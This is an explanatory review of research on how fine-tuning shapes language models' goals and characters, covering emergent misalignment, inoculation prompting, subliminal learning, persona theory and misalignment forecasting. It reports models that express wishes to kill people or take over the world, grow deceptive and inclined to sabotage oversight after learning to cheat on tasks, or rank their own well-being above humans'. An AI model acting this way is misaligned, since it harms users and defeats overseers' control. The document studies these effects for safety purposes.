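Friedl and colleagues add that an agent's past behaviour is a limited guide to its decisions in new circumstances. The results they cite assume that the agent's goal is known and fixed, but a learned goal may be one that nobody expected. Brown and Young partly avoid this problem by learning from other agents' choices in situations where goals conflict. Their method works only if developers can create those situations safely and the other agents are similar enough.

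Some of the qualitative findings are more likely to hold elsewhere. Developers train language models in several stages, and the earlier stages probably have some effect on what the later ones produce. But the maze experiments can't establish whether a trait from an early stage survives a later one, or how strongly.

### Predictable but wrong

A predictable goal can still be the wrong one. The model predicts that the red-cross agent will usually choose the blue cross over the red ring. If its designers wanted it to pursue red things, they would know in advance that it had learned the wrong goal. The forum post raises a related worry about relying on simplicity, since a very capable system might find a simpler goal that its designers had missed.

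A forecast lets designers change the training before anything goes wrong. Suppose they want an agent that pursues crosses of any colour. The model predicts that an agent trained only on a red cross will reach the blue cross in 58% of rounds when the alternative is a red ring. Adding a second stage with a black cross raises the prediction to 73%, because the two goals share only their shape. Beginning with a red diamond instead lowers it to 20%. All three agents learn to reach a red cross, so their performance on that task alone would give a designer no reason to prefer one kind of training to another.

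## Whether the dispositions of language models follow from their training data

When the maze agents trained on two goals in turn, what they learned from the second depended on the first. Language models go through much more training than this before they are fine-tuned. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of mostly human writing. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make the network answer questions helpfully. A persona is a character that the network can write as, such as a patient teacher or an internet troll.

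Pretraining probably supplies most of the bias that matters at that point, on top of the general bias towards simple functions. A network that has learned from many stories about crooked programmers may connect bad code with other bad conduct, even if no fine-tuning example makes that connection. Someone who knows what usually goes together in human writing might therefore be able to predict what a model will learn from a narrow set of examples. Several surprising results fit this idea well, but researchers mostly explained them afterwards, and most concern a model's traits and its answers to questions rather than the goals it pursues.

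### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers containing security holes. The model's answers to unrelated questions then sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world, while those of a model fine-tuned on secure code did not. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment. None of the training examples mentioned harming anyone, so they were consistent with both "write insecure code" and "behave maliciously".

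The best-known figure, a 20% rate of misaligned answers, overstates how often this happened. It came from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards to show interesting behaviour, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. On 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) soon found the effect in other settings. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of bad advice in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every bad-advice dataset caused broad misalignment, and more than insecure code did. When a user needed cash quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not cause misalignment.

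Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, which is closer to the games used in most research on goal misgeneralization. They trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and rewarded it for inaccurate answers in one field. The misalignment spread well beyond that field. Only this spread counts as misgeneralization, since training rewarded the inaccurate answers themselves. Because a reward carries much less information than a written example, they suggest that training may have drawn on something already present in the model.

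More realistic training had weaker effects. When a model learned to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Training on answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Most open models tested since then haven't shown the effect reliably. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code with two random seeds each. They had each model complete 240 sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, and used another model to score the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower a model scored after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code. The seven models it omits showed no significant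 effect.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only the first two models showed a significant effect with both seeds. Noise may account for much of the apparent disagreement between seeds in the other three. For example, Llama's 0.99 was not significant, but Qwen3-235B's 1.02 was. Two seeds per model are also too few to estimate how often each result would appear.

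Larger models were more susceptible to emergent misalignment, and the models that showed it consistently all had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern. It reports that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores on the original eight questions in all four model families it tested, two from OpenAI and two very large Qwen models.

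The type of training data also matters. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, James Chua and colleagues found that the mid-sized Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice, but never after training on insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% after training on medical data, 34.5% on financial data and 27.3% on sports data, based on eight answers to each of 168 unrelated prompts. The effect is real, but a forecast that any narrow flaw would make any model malicious would usually have been wrong.

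Almost all of these figures come from scoring what models write. An answer about taking over the world shows that fine-tuning changed what the model writes, which already matters to people who use it. It doesn't show that the model would take steps towards that end over a long task. The CoinRun agent's behaviour was much simpler, but the agent did act, by moving through the level.

### Why the broad lesson comes easily

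Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why models learn the broad rule when the narrow one also fits the training data. They compared a generally misaligned model with one that gave bad answers only in the training field. The generally misaligned solution consistently reached a lower loss on the narrow data, according to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, add that the general solution was much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability.

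Measuring the two solutions directly goes further than saying that inductive bias must have favoured the broad rule. However, the researchers compared them after they knew which solution training produces. The comparison also doesn't explain why malice in general should be easier to learn than bad financial advice.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one Qwen model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the learning rate rose and fell. They were looking for a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but left the model better aligned. The differences they found were small and shrank as they asked more questions. In most cases, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more misaligned it was elsewhere. They tested only one model and one dataset, but the results suggest that what the model learns beyond the narrow data doesn't depend on the details of the schedule.

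Whether narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly misaligned depends on when training stops. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every few steps. After 8 of 40 steps, one run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code, but its alignment was not yet significantly worse than that of the model trained on secure code. The runs that ended up misaligned had learned, on average, 93% of the task at the last saved copy for which this was still true of their alignment. The models therefore learn the narrow behaviour first, and much of the broad change comes when they have little left to learn about the task but are still fitting the data more closely. The narrow and broad changes were harder to separate in models trained on medical advice.

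Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for the source of the broad change. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, few of which are active at once. Theirs had learned 2.1 million features from pretraining text. The team picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, then raised or lowered each one to see how the model's answers changed.

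Ten features had strong effects. Raising the activation of the strongest, named the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and lowering it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In pretraining text, the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some retrained o3-mini models. The experiment is the best evidence that the bias comes from pretraining, because it shows that a feature learned from human text helps cause the misaligned answers.

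Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues described in 2025, apply a similar idea to any trait that someone can describe in words. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the vector is a difference between two averages:

$$v_{\text{trait}} = \text{mean activity with the trait} - \text{mean activity without it}$$

Chen's team found vectors in a model's activity that correspond to evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding a vector to the activity strengthens its trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Activity along these vectors also changed with training data and with instructions in the prompt, so researchers can monitor it to detect shifts in a model's character during training.

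### A theory of characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a theory of the same name that would unify these results. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit the basic idea to earlier writers. In their view, a network learns in pretraining to write as many different characters, because predicting a speech or a story requires some grasp of the speaker's aims and personality. Later training selects one character, "the Assistant", and refines it. On this theory, training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

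A strict version of the theory treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. Let h be a hypothesis about the Assistant's character, x a request and y the answer in the training example. Then

$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(h) \times P(y \mid x, h)$$

For example, suppose that before fine-tuning, a model assigns a 98% probability to the Assistant being a careful expert, 1.9% to its being careless and 0.1% to its being malicious. When asked for ordinary code, the expert writes insecure code 1% of the time, and the careless and malicious characters do so half the time. The third column of the table shows the probabilities after fine-tuning on three insecure answers. The last column shows what they would be if the user had asked for insecure code and all three characters were equally likely to supply it.

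| The Assistant's character | Before training | After three insecure answers | If the user asked for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful expert | 98% | 0.04% | 98% |
| Careless | 1.9% | 95% | 1.9% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% |

Three examples are enough to rule out the expert almost entirely, but thousands more would not separate the careless character from the malicious one. Both write insecure code equally often, so the odds between them stay at the 19 to 1 set by pretraining. The persona account therefore narrows the candidates from all possible rules to familiar kinds of people, but which one the model learns still depends on the prior.

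Marks and colleagues don't estimate any of these priors, so the theory is hard to test on the size of an effect. It is as compatible with a rate of 6% as with one of 20%. It could also have explained either result when Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of bad advice. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, perhaps because subtle errors suggest an intent to deceive and absurd ones suggest a joke. If absurd advice had caused more misalignment, the explanation could have been that only a truly malicious character would tell a person never to see a doctor.

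A rival explanation is that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and think that explanations based on personas may describe a correlation rather than a mechanism. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it, which fits erosion, though they note that those models might just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. But Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so erosion can't be the whole explanation in that case.

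All of this came after the discovery of emergent misalignment, but the theory's most direct support comes from an experiment that deliberately changed pretraining. Marks and colleagues report that Cameron Tice and colleagues added more descriptions of badly behaved AI to one model's pretraining text and more descriptions of well-behaved AI to another's. The differences carried over into the assistants later trained from these models, as one would expect if an assistant takes its character partly from the characters in its pretraining text.

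### Changing what an example implies

The last column of the table corresponds to a method called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) left the answers in a training set unchanged but added an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then removed the instruction when they tested the model.

In a simple experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to school maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated requests. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new requests in English but still often in capitals. When the instruction mentioned capitals instead, the model answered in lower-case Spanish. Every training answer had both habits, so the maths answers alone can't explain why only one carried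 over.

The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples greatly reduced misaligned answers on other topics, and the model still learned to write insecure code. A control instruction about writing code for users, with no reference to errors, didn't help.

Tan and colleagues expected this effect before they tested for it, and a prediction made in advance counts for more than an explanation of a known result. But they had some earlier evidence to go on, because Betley's team had already found that insecure code caused less misalignment when the user wanted it for teaching. Unlike Marks and colleagues, Tan and colleagues explain the effect by arguing that an instruction that calls for a trait makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. Both explanations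 predict that an instruction will work only if the model interprets it in the right way.

One experiment tested that prediction using meanings the researchers made up. They first taught a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told it was Bob and in capitals when told it was Alice. Then they trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. Including "You are Bob" in the training prompts suppressed Spanish about as well as asking for Spanish directly, but "You are Alice" had a much weaker effect on capitals. The prediction therefore held for Bob but only partly for Alice, and the researchers don't know why.

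Another of their results is hard to explain for any account that relies on common sense. They fine-tuned a model to express unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became misaligned on other topics, even though liking bad recorder music is no sign of malice in people. Inoculating against malice still reduced the misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model had "perceived" malign intent in the examples. If so, its associations differ from ours, and someone who tried to forecast its behavior by asking what a character with these tastes is like would not have predicted the misalignment.

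The method also does not fully remove the unwanted trait. The inoculated models could still show broad misalignment when given an instruction at test time about how securely they write code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar problem with another remedy, mixing the insecure code with ordinary examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Models trained on the mixture looked aligned in the standard tests, even when much of the data was insecure code. But they gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding, and did so more often when the mixture had contained more insecure code. This held for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

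In the mazes, training on levels that separated the proxy from the intended goal could make an agent pursue the intended goal. Here the models seem to have learned from the extra examples which requests to behave well on, because all the good examples were about one kind of request and the bad ones about another. "Be helpful, except in coding" fits such a mixture at least as well as "be helpful". This also makes it harder to interpret Wang and colleagues' finding that only 200 harmless examples removed emergent misalignment, as measured on 44 general questions. Such questions might not reveal misalignment that appears only around code.

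### Traits without meaning

Subliminal learning is harder to fit into a theory about characters. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. They fine-tune a second model, the student, only on those numbers. When researchers ask the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes expresses enthusiasm for cats. Cloud's team found this reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and in a small Qwen model. Another group found it in a small model from Google.

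The student model's new love of cats follows from its training data in the sense that a teacher model with that trait produced the data. But nobody could have inferred the trait from numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A theory that relies on what examples mean to people would have predicted no change in the student.

Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. The 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the rest unchanged. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on open models. If the title is right, whether a trait spreads can depend on which weights are trained, a source of bias that has little to do with human text. Many of the experiments on emergent misalignment also used LoRA, although the OpenAI models in *Persona-Model Collapse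 in Emergent Misalignment* became misaligned when all of their weights changed.

A liking for cats is a trait, or at most a conversational preference. Tan and colleagues report early signs that inoculation can block such transfer, which would suggest that the hidden signal and the instruction affect some of the same mechanisms.

### Preferences that models share

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring goals in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two events they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

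From the answers they estimated how much each model values each event. They assumed that the value of an event x varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with standard deviation σ. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is worth one point more than y on average and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

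Larger models' answers fitted this formula better and contradicted each other less. A model contradicts itself if, for example, it prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot. A model that answered at random would contradict itself in a quarter of all triples of options, since 2 of the 8 possible combinations of answers are circular. The largest models did so in fewer than 1%.

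The values also became more alike as models grew more capable, even across companies. Mazeika and colleagues hypothesise that this is because the models' pretraining data overlap heavily, which would make it roughly similar to how Parsons thought people absorb common values from their society. But they didn't vary the pretraining data, and companies also fine-tune their assistants towards similar ideals, which could produce the same pattern. Measurement noise could contribute too, because more capable models answer more consistently. If half of the variation in each model's scores were noise, two models with identical underlying preferences would show a correlation of only about 0.5, and with 10% noise they would show 0.9. Capable models' scores would therefore look more alike even if their preferences were no closer than those of weaker models.

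The models share some values that no developer would have chosen. The researchers fitted a curve to the value that a model put on saving N people in each country, then worked out how many people in one country it treated as equal to one in another. GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. OpenAI presumably never rewarded the model for either ranking, so these preferences are random in the sense that the training signal doesn't explain them, though they may still have causes in the training text. Nobody appears to have predicted the rankings.

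A ranking of this kind amounts to a goal only if it guides action. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models picked the option with the highest estimated value more than 60% of the time. This shows that the preferences carry over from choices between A and B to answers in the model's own words. Answering a question still falls well short of crossing a maze to reach one object and leaving another behind, as the maze agents did.

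### Whose preferences are they?

A single model can also express more than one set of preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) had Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, choose among 500 tasks, first as the ordinary Assistant and then under 15 instructions that each described a different character. The researchers estimated values for each version separately and found characters whose preferences clearly differed from the Assistant's. The weights were the same throughout, so a measurement taken from the Assistant describes one character the network can produce, and another prompt may bring out a different one.

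Later training doesn't affect all such characters in the same way. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) reports that training can make a model respond more strongly to personas in general but less strongly to a particular attribute. But the effects mostly kept their direction. Allowing each attribute and task its own rate of change improved predictions on 45 new questions, though less reliably in some models than in others.

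The persona selection model attributes goals to the characters a network writes, not to the network itself. In one example, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the phrase with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged that goal. But maximising paperclips is the standard example in writing about AI takeover, so the network had already learned a goal it could give to an AI character with a secret. The example shows where the content of a stated goal can come from. It is not evidence that the model had this goal, because the prompt had already told it to have a secret.

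The theory's main critics object that something may lie behind the character. In what Marks and colleagues call the shoggoth view, after a fictional monster, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant only while this serves its own purposes. In the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. In the router view, which falls between these two, later training builds a simple mechanism for switching between characters. For example, if training rewarded keeping users engaged, a model could learn to change characters until one of them held the user's attention. The whole system would then pursue engagement even though no character in it had that aim. Marks and colleagues expect such a goal to be easy to guess from the training signal because the mechanism would be so simple.

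Marks and colleagues say they don't know how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. The forum post *are we aligning the model or just its mask* applies the theory to common safety methods and concludes that the effect of each method depends on the answer. If there is an agent behind the character, a method that improves the character may leave that agent unchanged.

One experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect what a language model writes as the user. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message saying that a coin flip would decide between a task the Assistant likes and one it dislikes. They cut the message off just before the result, so the network had to continue the user's words. In one version, it wrote "heads", which led to the preferred task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference appeared across 50 versions, including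 ones where tails led to the preferred task. The pretrained network behind Claude had given the two sides roughly equal probabilities.

Later training therefore did more than select a character for one side of a conversation. Proponents of the shoggoth view can argue that the network itself now has preferences, and proponents of the operating-system view that the Assistant's traits spread to everything the network writes. Both explanations fit, and Marks and colleagues concede that the evidence doesn't decide between them.

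They explain other awkward cases similarly. Chatbots have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or contradicted themselves within a few lines about whether 3 + 5 = 8, which real people rarely do. They attribute this to a network that is trying to write a believable character but lacks the skill. That may well be right, but a theory is difficult to refute if it counts human-like behaviour as support and strange behaviour as a failure of execution.

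The theory's best independent support concerns where a model's concepts come from. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could read emotions from the internal activity of pretrained models as accurately as from the fine-tuned versions. The result fits the claim that later training mostly draws on existing concepts. But the theory also needs goals to come largely from pretraining, and having a concept of anger is different from having a goal.

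If the theory is correct, unwanted motives should be familiar ones, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than the alien preferences that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. This could change as reinforcement learning takes up more of training. Networks that learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone had no human characters to draw on, so their ability to pursue a win can't have come from personas. Marks and colleagues expect much more later training to create more room for goals that don't come from personas. They had not noticed the theory getting worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when later training grew a great deal, but they give no measurements to support this impression.

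### Forecasts from the training data

Some researchers have tried to forecast how fine-tuning will change a model, including which questions will draw harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity on each test question before any narrow fine-tuning. This activity predicted 20–50% of the variation between questions in how harmful the answers were after fine-tuning. The model's earlier state therefore contained some information about where it would become misaligned. The rest of the variation depended on other things, including the fine-tuning data, since different datasets affected different questions.

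*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger test. Each of its more than 5,000 questions names a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of bad behaviour, such as sycophancy or deception. The forecaster estimates how likely training on the dataset is to clearly increase that behaviour. The researchers determined the correct answers by training the models and giving each one 200 multiple-choice questions about each behaviour before and after training.

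They asked 17 of the best available language models to read a sample of the data and make the forecasts. Each model's score is the probability that it gives a higher number to a randomly chosen case where the behaviour increased than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The 17 models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast the effects of training on themselves scored 0.448, slightly worse than chance, though these were weaker models and may just have been bad forecasters.

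Chen and colleagues then broke the problem into parts. One language model searched the dataset for harmful patterns, and another rated how strongly the patterns pushed towards each type of behaviour. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how often that behaviour had increased in earlier runs and how often the model showed it before training. This forecaster scored 0.801 on five models more capable than any it had learned from, with datasets that were also new to it. As with the maze agents, the forecast was not blind, but the test was hard.

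Its probabilities were also reasonably accurate. Their average squared error was 0.134. The behaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so someone who knew that figure and gave the same 22% forecast every time would have had an error of

$$0.22 \times 0.78 \approx 0.172$$

The forecaster's error was about a fifth smaller than that. It can rank the cases well, but its prediction for a particular model and dataset is still fairly uncertain.

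Almost all of the forecaster's success came from one number, the strongest push towards any kind of misbehaviour in the dataset. This fits emergent misalignment, where a narrow flaw makes many kinds of behaviour worse at once. The forecaster was therefore much better at predicting whether a dataset would corrupt a model than how. The model's behaviour before training was almost no help, and predictions based on it alone were worse than chance.

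This last finding only concerns differences between models, so it doesn't count against pretraining as the source of the bias. If nearly all models learn from similar text, they could share a strong tendency to turn narrow flaws into broad ones. That tendency would influence every outcome without explaining why one model differs from another, and the dataset would account for most of the differences, as it did here.

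The forecasts have also not yet been shown to predict behaviour outside the multiple-choice tests. Chen and colleagues used them to find and remove suspect examples from a real collection of training conversations, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rest. In an automated audit with long, open conversations, misbehaviour rose by 0.09 points with filtering and by 0.13 points without it, a difference within the margin of error. All of the training was supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples, so the method has not been tested on reinforcement learning.
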